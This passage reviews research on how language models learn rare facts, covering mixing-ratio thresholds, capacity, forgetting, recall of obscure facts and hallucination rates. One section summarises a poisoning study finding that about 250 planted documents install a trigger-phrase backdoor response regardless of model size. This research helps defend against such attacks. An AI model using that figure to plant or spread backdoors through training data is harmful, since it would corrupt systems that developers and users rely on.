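They first varied the model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using data about 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens. At each mixing ratio from 10% to 40%, accuracy stayed close to zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to above 60%. This rise occurred at smaller model sizes when the mixing ratio was higher.

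Changing the mixing ratio at a fixed size produced a similar threshold. The 70-million-parameter model gave these averages over three runs:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 35% | 28% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 58% |

A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million people to learn about changed more abruptly, scoring close to zero at ratios up to 30% and about 80% at 40%. Gu and colleagues also found such thresholds in the validation loss. That loss varies continuously, so the thresholds are not a side effect of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

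Even at mixing ratios of 20% or 30%, each person is rare in the training data, because the biographies cover hundreds of thousands of people. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so at a ratio of 20%, any one person appears about once in 150 batches of a million tokens. With 10,000 people, each would appear equally often at a mixing ratio of 0.6%.

High ratios also affect the comparison by reducing the web text that competes with the biographies for capacity. Raising the ratio from 20% to 80% makes each biography four times as common and cuts web text from 80% of the mixture to 20%, so each biography becomes 16 times as common relative to web text.

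### More exposures do not make up for a low share

Longer training did not help two models that were below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual length, at a ratio of 20%. Its accuracy stayed near zero even after it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures per biography.

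A comparison at equal exposures shows the effect of share more clearly. In three runs, the 70-million-parameter model had about 400 exposures to each of 320,000 biographies, diluted with different amounts of web text:

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |

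The run with the lowest accuracy was also the longest. The last row shows that the model has room for most of the biographies. Each person's random details take about 46 bits, so 320,000 people take about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what a model of this size can store at 2 bits per parameter. At a ratio of 20%, the model evidently used that capacity for something else.

Diluting the biographies also lengthens the gaps between exposures, so forgetting could explain the results in the table. Gu and colleagues repeated these runs with batches of half and twice the size. Doubling the batch size at a ratio of 20% puts as many biographies in each batch as a ratio of 40% does at the original size. Both runs then have the same gap between exposures, about 76 steps, and the same total number of steps. They differ only in how much web text surrounds the biographies. The pattern across mixing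 ratios was the same at every batch size, whereas these two runs should have had similar results if the gap in steps were decisive. The results therefore depended on a biography's share of the tokens rather than the number of steps between exposures.

This result fits the prediction that, when steps are small, the balance between common and rare data determines the final model. It does not rule out forgetting, because larger batches mean fewer steps between exposures but each step uses more web text.

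### How training time grows near the threshold

The simplest theories of training predict that a feature with half the share of the training data takes twice as many steps to learn. Gu and colleagues tested this by recording how many steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy at ratios from 80% down to 20%. The number of steps grew in proportion to $1/r$ at ratios above 40%, as predicted, but much faster below 40%.

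They fitted a power law to the training times needed to reach 40% accuracy at ratios between 30% and 55%. Its exponent was about 3.8, so halving the ratio multiplies the training time by about 14. But at a ratio of 25%, training took more than 2.9 times as long as the power law predicted, and more than twice as long as an exponential curve predicted.

According to the theory of capacity, a model below its threshold never stores the facts. Experiments can't distinguish this from a model that would store them only after impractically long training. The difference matters little to a developer, because a small drop in a feature's share of the training data can turn it from one that needs somewhat more training into one that no practical amount of training will teach.

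However, a threshold in the mixing ratio does not prove that a model lacks capacity. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively. The larger model had to learn details of 10,000 people, which take up about half a million bits, while a model of that size can store about 14 billion bits. It is very unlikely to have run out of capacity after less than one token per parameter. When the number of training tokens is fixed, a lower ratio also means fewer exposures, and these models probably had too few exposures or too little training overall. The long runs at 70 million parameters are better evidence for the knapsack account because they take both explanations into account.

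### How fast the threshold falls with size

To measure how the threshold share depends on model size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups of 100, with group frequencies that followed a power law. Biographies made up 1% of the mixture. For each model, the researchers went through the groups from most to least common and took the first group with an accuracy below 80% as the threshold.

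The threshold share fell with model size $M$ as

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto M^{-1.152} .$$

A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer. The theory of capacity had predicted 19 times, from an exponent of 1.283. The close agreement is impressive because that prediction came from a separate measurement of the loss on web text. Both exponents come from fitted lines, so the difference between them may be just noise.

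Capacity alone may not explain the result. If all the models trained on the same number of tokens, a fact that made up a 14th as much of the data was also seen a 14th as often. The larger models may therefore have needed fewer exposures as well as a smaller share, and a single exponent cannot separate the two.

### A rule planted in mathematical text

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for a task that does have a rule, calculating the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with their own worked examples, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. As with the biographies, accuracy stayed low until the model or the mixing ratio was large enough, then rose sharply.

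There are 99 million possible problems of this kind, because each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 99 and the line can't be vertical. In a typical run at a ratio of 40%, the model trained on fewer than 3.5 million of them but answered 60% of new problems correctly, which it cannot have done by recalling whole problems.

A second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers, each between 0 and 99. It had far more possible inputs, with $10^{60}$ different lists. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different lists.

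The model may still have relied on memorisation more than these results suggest. The training examples spell out each step, such as comparing 47 with 83 and keeping 83. Only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers are possible, and 3,500 lists contain about 100,000 comparisons, so the model could have memorised the outcomes of many pairs and learned only to chain them together. A worked slope problem likewise breaks down into subtractions and a fraction to simplify, and each of these steps has far fewer possible inputs than the whole problem. The comparison task of Huang and colleagues is a stricter test of whether a model has found a rule, because the test pairs never appear in training.

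### From planted facts to real ones

The largest models in these experiments have 4.7 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the larger one was trained only briefly. Huang and colleagues used at most 210 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the 23.8 trillion in the Beam model's training mixture. They caution that features much rarer than the ones they studied might behave differently as models grow. Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat most of their runs with different random starting parameters, although the three sets of runs at 70 million parameters agreed well.

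Real text is also less uniform than planted material. The invented biographies all have the same form and about the same difficulty, which helps make the thresholds sharp. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between kinds of knowledge, so a model's average accuracy on something like Wikipedia could rise smoothly even if each fact in it has its own threshold.

These experiments are far from current practice, as extrapolating the measured exponent to a larger model shows. With 320,000 people, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each made up about nine ten-millionths of the tokens. If the exponent of 1.152 held for a model 1,000 times larger, the share needed to begin learning would be about 2,900 times lower. A 100-token biography would then have to appear only about once in 300 billion tokens, or about 80 times in a corpus the size of Beam's. The gap between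 appearances would be longer than the longest OLMo run, and no planted experiment of this kind has tested whether a model can retain a fact for that long.

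## Experiments that separate the number of examples from their share of the data

Researchers can test whether a model needs a certain number of examples of a feature or a certain share by adding unrelated data while keeping those examples the same, so that only their share falls. The extra data should make the feature harder to learn if limited capacity or forgetting is the obstacle, but should do no harm if only the number of examples matters, as in Wang's analysis of rare events.

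Gu and colleagues tested whether the share of the data matters by diluting biographies with other data. About 400 exposures were enough for the model to learn most facts when biographies made up 80% of the mixture, but not when they made up 20%. Two larger experiments from 2025 seem to contradict each other on this question.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a single feature, an unusual response to a particular phrase, in 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random through the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

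No model learned the response from 100 documents, and every size learned it from 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share 22 times smaller. The models learned the response at similar stages of training, especially with 500 documents. Halfway through training, a model of any size has been trained on about half of the planted documents, so the models needed similar numbers of them to learn the response.

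In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a different response. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen. However, when a batch contained many planted examples, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect the model needs a certain number of updates that include the feature, however many examples each update contains. This could also help explain why Huang and colleagues found that models learned less from rare examples delivered in large, widely spaced bursts.

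The planted examples were diluted most in fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of unrelated examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted examples an 8-billion-parameter model needed.

### The same text in a larger corpus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that dilution did matter. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into ordinary web text, randomly assigning each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The smaller corpus was the first part of the larger one, and both contained the same inserted texts, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

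On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's memory improved more slowly with repetition when it trained on the larger corpus. A text repeated 16 times appeared about once every 3,000 steps in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one. In the shorter run, 16 repeats were enough for the model to almost always pick a biography's missing detail from a list of candidates when given the rest of the biography.

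Wei and colleagues also compared the two sizes on the larger corpus. They measured how well a model's loss distinguishes texts in its training data from similar texts outside it. The score is the probability that a training text has a lower loss than an outside one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Repeats | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
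|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on none of these texts scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same comparisons, so scores in that range are no better than chance. A single exposure therefore had no effect that this measure could detect at either size. With more repeats, the larger model needed roughly a quarter as many exposures as the smaller one to reach similar scores. Its scores after 4 and 16 repeats were close to or higher than the smaller model's after 16 and 64.

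Wei and colleagues found slower improvement in the larger corpus, which shows that each exposure to a text has less effect there. They conclude that memory depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. If only the share mattered, 80 repeats in the larger corpus would have no more effect than 16 in the smaller one. The slower improvement doesn't show that each exposure has exactly a fifth of the effect.

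They also varied when the texts appeared. They trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, confining all the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. Models trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end. Models trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than those trained on them throughout. The number of insertions and their share of the whole corpus were the same in every run, so neither is enough to predict what a model will retain.

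Part of this forgetting could come from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\omega$ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the parameters by $1-\eta\omega$. The fraction of an earlier update that survives this shrinking is about

$$e^{-\omega\sum\eta},$$

where the sum runs over all later steps. With Wei and colleagues' settings, between about 35% and 55% of each update from the first quarter should survive to the end of training. The models had nevertheless forgotten the texts, so later training must have overwritten much of what was left. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested this directly with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made models forget faster, but in all four cases they forgot faster than the decay alone would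 predict.

### How many exposures a fact needs

The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on what counts as knowing it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the total information models stored. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, a GPT-2 model stored about 1 bit per parameter, a fairly mild drop for a tenfold cut in exposures.

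Adding junk data, which was of no use for the test, made the loss of capacity much more severe. With seven junk tokens for every useful token, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even with 100 exposures to each useful fact, although the useful facts' share of the tokens fell only by a factor of 8. Like Gu and colleagues' results with biographies, this shows that a fixed number of exposures does not guarantee a fixed amount of learning for large collections of arbitrary facts.

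In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) traced the learning curve for individual facts in more natural text. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. Each fact appeared in hundreds of short, differently worded documents, including advertisements and forum replies. Models with 360 million parameters then answered multiple-choice questions about the facts. Accuracy in English rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%, climbing steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelling off near 1,000.

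These facts also made up a small share of the data. Each document was about 20 tokens long, so 300 exposures accounted for about 6,000 of 7.2 billion tokens, or less than one in a million. But the models trained for only 4,600 steps, so a fact with 300 exposures appeared about every 15 steps. In a run of a million steps, the same 300 exposures would be more than 3,000 steps apart. The figure of 300 therefore applies to short training runs, and a longer run might need more exposures.

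Seeing a fact in one language also did little to help a model answer questions about it in another. When Gaber and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language helped about 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the value was 5.9%.

To test whether differences in grammar or script were responsible, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Knowledge still did not transfer between the copies. A fact that appears 100 times in each of two languages has an overall count of 200, but these models learned it more like two facts with 100 exposures each. Related phrases can add to the effective number of examples, as in the "beautiful five days" experiment, but exact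 translations may add almost nothing.

How much a model forgets between exposures affects how many it needs. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps. Under a power law, if half of the gain from an exposure remains after 100 steps and a quarter after 1,000, an eighth remains after 10,000. If forgetting were exponential and the model lost half of what remained every 100 steps, only about a thousandth of the gain would be left after 1,000. Gains from widely spaced exposures are therefore more likely to accumulate under a power law.

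With smaller batches, which put more steps between exposures, a 7-billion-parameter model forgot faster and could learn fewer facts. Gu and colleagues found no such effect on their thresholds, but they tested only batch sizes from half to twice the original.

### When size and data grow together

Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and data together, while Wei and colleagues compared different amounts of data at the same model size. A larger model needs fewer exposures, so it may offset the dilution. Bordt and colleagues tested this by planting benchmark questions in the training data and comparing a model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on unseen ones.

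One experiment kept the data at 7 billion tokens and varied the model size. Four exposures raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Another experiment kept the model at 124 million parameters and increased the data. Twelve exposures raised accuracy by 18 points when the model trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of data, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the compute-optimal amount.

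Finally, they increased both in proportion:

| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | After 4 exposures | After 12 exposures | Gain from 12 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 15 points |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 25 points |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 32 points |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 30 points |

From the first row to the last, the questions' share of the data fell by a factor of 13, yet the benefit of 12 exposures doubled. The smallest model gained 15 points, less than the 18 it gained with twice as much data, so differences of a few points are probably noise, but the overall pattern is much larger than that.

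Bordt and colleagues found a similar balance in forgetting. They took partly trained OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, showed them benchmark questions four times, and continued training on ordinary text. The larger model gained 17 points on average, then lost 87% of that gain over the next 25,000 steps. It had 5.9 times as many parameters as the smaller model and took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. If this holds more widely, adding data in proportion to model size would leave forgetting about the same.

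Gu and colleagues' law, in which the threshold share falls as $M^{-1.152}$, makes nearly the same prediction. The number of examples needed is the threshold share times the amount of data, so

$$n_{\text{needed}} \propto D\,M^{-1.152}.$$

If the data grows in proportion to model size, this becomes $M^{-0.152}$, so the number of examples needed would fall by only about 37% from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main comparison in Souly and colleagues' experiment scaled data and size together, so its finding that about 250 documents were needed at every size is compatible with a threshold in the share.

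The runs at a fixed model size are harder to reconcile with a threshold share. If the planted documents had to make up a fixed share of the data, going from half to double the usual amount of data would require four times as many of them. But 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough in every case, so the number needed grew by less than a factor of 2.5. The fine-tuning result fits a fixed threshold share even less well, because 100 times more unrelated data had little effect. Model size can explain much of the apparent conflict, but something else must also have kept unrelated data from diluting the planted response.

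### One rule or many facts

Every document that Souly and colleagues planted was an example of the same rule for how to respond, whereas Gu and colleagues' models had to store separate details about each person.

In the knapsack theory, this difference could let a rule survive at a lower share. If a feature has share $f$, takes $k$ bits to store and saves $s$ bits of loss each time it appears, each bit of capacity spent on it saves an average of

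$$\frac{f s}{k}$$

bits per observation. For an arbitrary fact, $s$ is about equal to $k$, so only the share matters. A rule that takes 50 bits to store and saves 500 each time could be ten times rarer than a fact and still be worth as much per bit. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it by diluting a simple rule and a large set of facts in the same training runs. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more examples.

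An experiment by Wei and colleagues partly tests one version of this explanation, in which their inserted texts were hard to remember because so many of them competed with one another. If that were true, removing some should have helped the model remember the rest. The researchers trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of three broad groups of inserted texts. Each model remembered its own group about as well as the model trained on all three did. The competition therefore seems to have come mainly from the ordinary web text, at least for inserted texts that made up less than a thousandth of the data.

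The two experiments also measured different things. Souly and colleagues tested whether a response was clearly present. By the end of training, all the models with 250 documents were far above the level that counted as success, so dilution could have weakened the response without bringing it below that level. Wei and colleagues used graded measures over a wide range of repetitions, so they could detect a partial loss of memory.

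### A cue that competes with nothing

The planted response may also have survived dilution because of its trigger phrase. In Kunstner and Bach's table model, updates for one word never change the row for another. A phrase that never appears in ordinary text may come close to having its own parameters, in which case more ordinary text would do little to erase what the model has learned about it. The biographies and book passages consist of common words, so they probably share more parameters with the rest of the data.

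This is also an inference, and the evidence is mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued training on ordinary text alone, the response slowly weakened, so a distinctive cue did not fully protect it. The rate varied across three ways of spacing the earlier examples, but three cases are too few to show why.

Gaber and colleagues came closer to comparing distinctive cues with ordinary ones by repeating their work with facts about invented people with common names. Accuracy levelled off at about 87%, compared with 96% for the made-up names. Interference from other people with the same names might explain the gap. But the questions about people were easier to guess, since the model answered 60% correctly before any exposure, and Gaber and colleagues suspect that real people with those names or flaws in the generated questions affected the results. A cleaner test would attach the same facts to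 unique names in one run and common names in another, then dilute both with the same ordinary text.

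## Observations of trained models: rare facts and model size

Planted facts are tidier than real ones, and most of the models that learned them were small. To study real facts in larger models, researchers take trained models of several sizes, estimate how often each fact occurs in the training text, ask the models about it, and compare accuracy with frequency and model size. This works for models that would be far too expensive to train for an experiment, but the researchers don't control the training data. Within one corpus, a fact that occurs ten times as often also has ten times the share of the text, so these studies usually can't show whether the count or the share matters.

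### Counting the documents that could teach a fact

The best-known study of this kind is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023). They used two collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the relevant training documents, meaning those that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents using entity linking, in which software labels each mention of a person, place or thing with a unique identifier. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

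They then tested two families of models with public training data: GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. Even on questions about very common facts, with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

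The document counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. If each relevant document has an independent one-in-three chance of stating the answer, a question with three relevant documents has about a 30% chance that none of them states it. Models may therefore miss some of the rarest questions because the training text never stated the answers.

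Questions about rare facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues argue against this because people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But those people had the source text in front of them, so their results suggest only that the questions about rare facts are not confusing. Common answers could still be easier to guess.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the documents cause the accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions at each level of frequency and deleted all their relevant documents from the training text, which removed about 30% of it. A model with 4.8 billion parameters trained on the rest did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on rare questions, because the model trained on the full text already answered few of them. The experiment therefore confirms that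 models learn common facts from the relevant documents, but it reveals little about what a model needs to learn a rare one.

Adding text from other sources may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts with few relevant documents in one tended to have few in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the question, was more promising. The model doesn't learn the fact this way, but it no longer needs to have stored it. With three Wikipedia paragraphs from a simple keyword search, the GPT-Neo models did better at every level of frequency, especially on rare facts. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraph themselves, the models, like people, did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones.

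### A model with a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions without retrieval. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, $10^{15}$, for competitive accuracy on rare questions.

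These estimates are very sensitive to the slope of the line. The BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size, but $10^{18}$ parameters is almost 6 million times the size of the largest one. The researchers also found that the required size varied between model families and question sets.

Kandpal and colleagues' line describes how slowly accuracy improves when developers enlarge a model but keep the same kind of training text and training method. A lack of storage space can't explain why the estimates are so high. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with $10^{15}$ parameters could hold 250 terabytes, about 500 times the size of BLOOM's English training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes over the data.

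### Same text, different sizes

Two smaller studies trained models of different sizes on the same text, so differences in data could not explain the results. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about which facts larger models learn better.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They labelled mentions of entities using hyperlinks, entity linking and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. They tested the models on PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on rarer facts.

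Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared four architectures, each at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the sentences that mention both its subject and its answer. In all four architectures, the larger model scored 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences. On more common facts, the larger model scored anywhere from 3.3 points lower to 4.1 points higher.

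The two studies disagree partly because they define "rare" differently. A fact that appears 500 times is rare in Christoph and colleagues' comparison but frequent in Gottesman and colleagues'. The tests also differ. Christoph and colleagues' models only had to rank a list of possible answers, which can reveal partial knowledge, while the LMEnt models had to produce the answer. Both results are compatible with a threshold share that falls as models grow. Small and large models would then both miss the rarest facts and learn the most common ones, and size would help most with the facts in between.

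Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly when a fact appears in $x$ sentences:

$$1-\frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}} .$$

A higher $\alpha$ means that a model learns more from each appearance. Solving the formula for a probability of one half gives the number of sentences each model needs:

| Architecture | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
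| GPT-2 | about 840 | about 320 |
| xLSTM | about 720 | about 280 |
| Mamba-2 | about 660 | about 210 |
| Llama | about 240 | about 110 |

In each architecture, the larger model needs fewer than half as many sentences as the smaller one. But the smaller Llama model (208 million parameters) needs fewer than the larger GPT-2 model (355 million), so architecture can matter more than a moderate difference in size.

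Frequency doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps. It learned roughly 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages since the previous test, and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. Some of the correct answers about rare facts may be guesses, because PopQA includes questions about people's religions and the countries places are in, which a model can guess from a name. Wording may also matter, since among common facts the model did slightly better on those whose passages more often explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

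### How popular a fact has to be

Outsiders can't count entities in the training text when developers keep it private, so Gu and colleagues used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a substitute for frequency. For each model, they went through the PopQA questions from most to least popular and kept a running accuracy. They set the threshold popularity at the point where this accuracy fell below 60% for the fifth time.

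Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the threshold popularity fell roughly as a power of model size. This agrees with the law found for planted biographies, though the slopes differed between families. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 have only three sizes each, so the evidence for a power law within those families is weak.

Page views are also an imperfect substitute for frequency. In Gottesman and colleagues' models, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. A celebrity's page may get millions of views while hardly any text mentions the celebrity's birthplace.

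Gu and colleagues found a similar overall trend across 30 models from several families and used it to estimate model sizes that developers had not published. They estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. For all four models they tried, the top of the interval was more than 20 times the bottom, so models with similar knowledge of obscure facts can evidently differ greatly in size.

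Developers often train larger models on more or better text, so improvements across released models that seem to come from size can come from the data instead. Gottesman and colleagues' models answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 13.9% for OLMo-2-1B, which is about the same size as their largest model but was trained on far more text. Most of the gap was on rare facts.

### Recalling scholarly references

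In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on another kind of obscure fact. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change (about 1.2 million papers) to preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 papers). An automated system checked the details of each reference, and a language model judged its relevance. Together, these two checks gave a score from 0 to 1.

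For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of papers on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and adding the number of papers explained another 18%.

According to this formula, a model has to be only about twice as large to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many papers. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with planted biographies, a fact ten times rarer required a model about seven times as large. The two results are not directly comparable, because the number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how often the training text mentions each paper. A model can answer the climate question with ten of the most famous papers out of a million,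 but ten references on rural school dropout make up almost a third of the papers on that topic.

Citation counts show more directly that larger models recall lesser-known papers. The median reference that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the sizes of the models used to fit the formula.

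### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

All these studies measure whether a model answers correctly, but a model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were correct. To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions, two in the original direction (such as where the band Oasis played its first gig) and two in reverse (such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). They counted the fact as recalled only if the model did well on all four.

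Larger models mainly stored more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without reasoning first.

Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

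| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The gap between storage and recall comes partly from the definitions, because a model can pass the storage test on one task but must pass the recall test on four questions. The Wikipedia text may also help a model guess. Still, the tests were the same for both groups of facts, and reasoning helped most with the rare facts, which suggests that many of the failures were failures of recall. Badhe and colleagues describe two other ways a model can miss an answer it has stored. Training after pretraining can make a model avoid obscure questions, and common methods of generating text exclude improbable words, which may include the correct one.

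These results suggest that Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation was much too pessimistic. Across all rows of the table, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of the rare facts directly and 79% with reasoning. Google has not published the model's size, but $10^{15}$ parameters would be more than 600 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is indirect, because a fact on a seldom-viewed page may still appear in more than 100 training documents. Even so, better data, longer training and reasoning have probably produced much of the improvement that Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from size alone.

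### Right answers and wrong guesses

A model that can't recall a fact can abstain or guess, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often it gives wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that measures accuracy and hallucination rate separately. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained.

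A large model can answer more questions correctly than a small one and also give more wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to 8% of all questions. A large model that answers 50% correctly but guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives wrong answers to 30% of all questions.

Real models show a similar separation. *AA-Omniscience* found that, among models with public parameters, larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, which has 9 billion parameters, outscored some models of similar or larger size on the test's overall measure of reliability.

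Larger models seem to make different kinds of mistakes. *KGHaluBench* (2026) distinguishes answers that show no real knowledge of the subject from answers that get its details wrong. Errors of the first kind fell from about 55% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% for larger commercial models, while errors of the second kind fell by only about 25%. In Smith and colleagues' study, the smallest Llama model produced 215 references, and the checking system could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models more often named a real paper but got the journal, year or co-author wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice.

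## Experiments that change the data, optimiser or architecture instead of the size

Larger models recall more obscure facts, but size may not be the only remedy, or the best one. Researchers can keep a model's size fixed and change its training data, optimiser or architecture. If one of these changes lets the model learn a rare feature, the result is evidence about what had been stopping it.

### Learning more facts from less data

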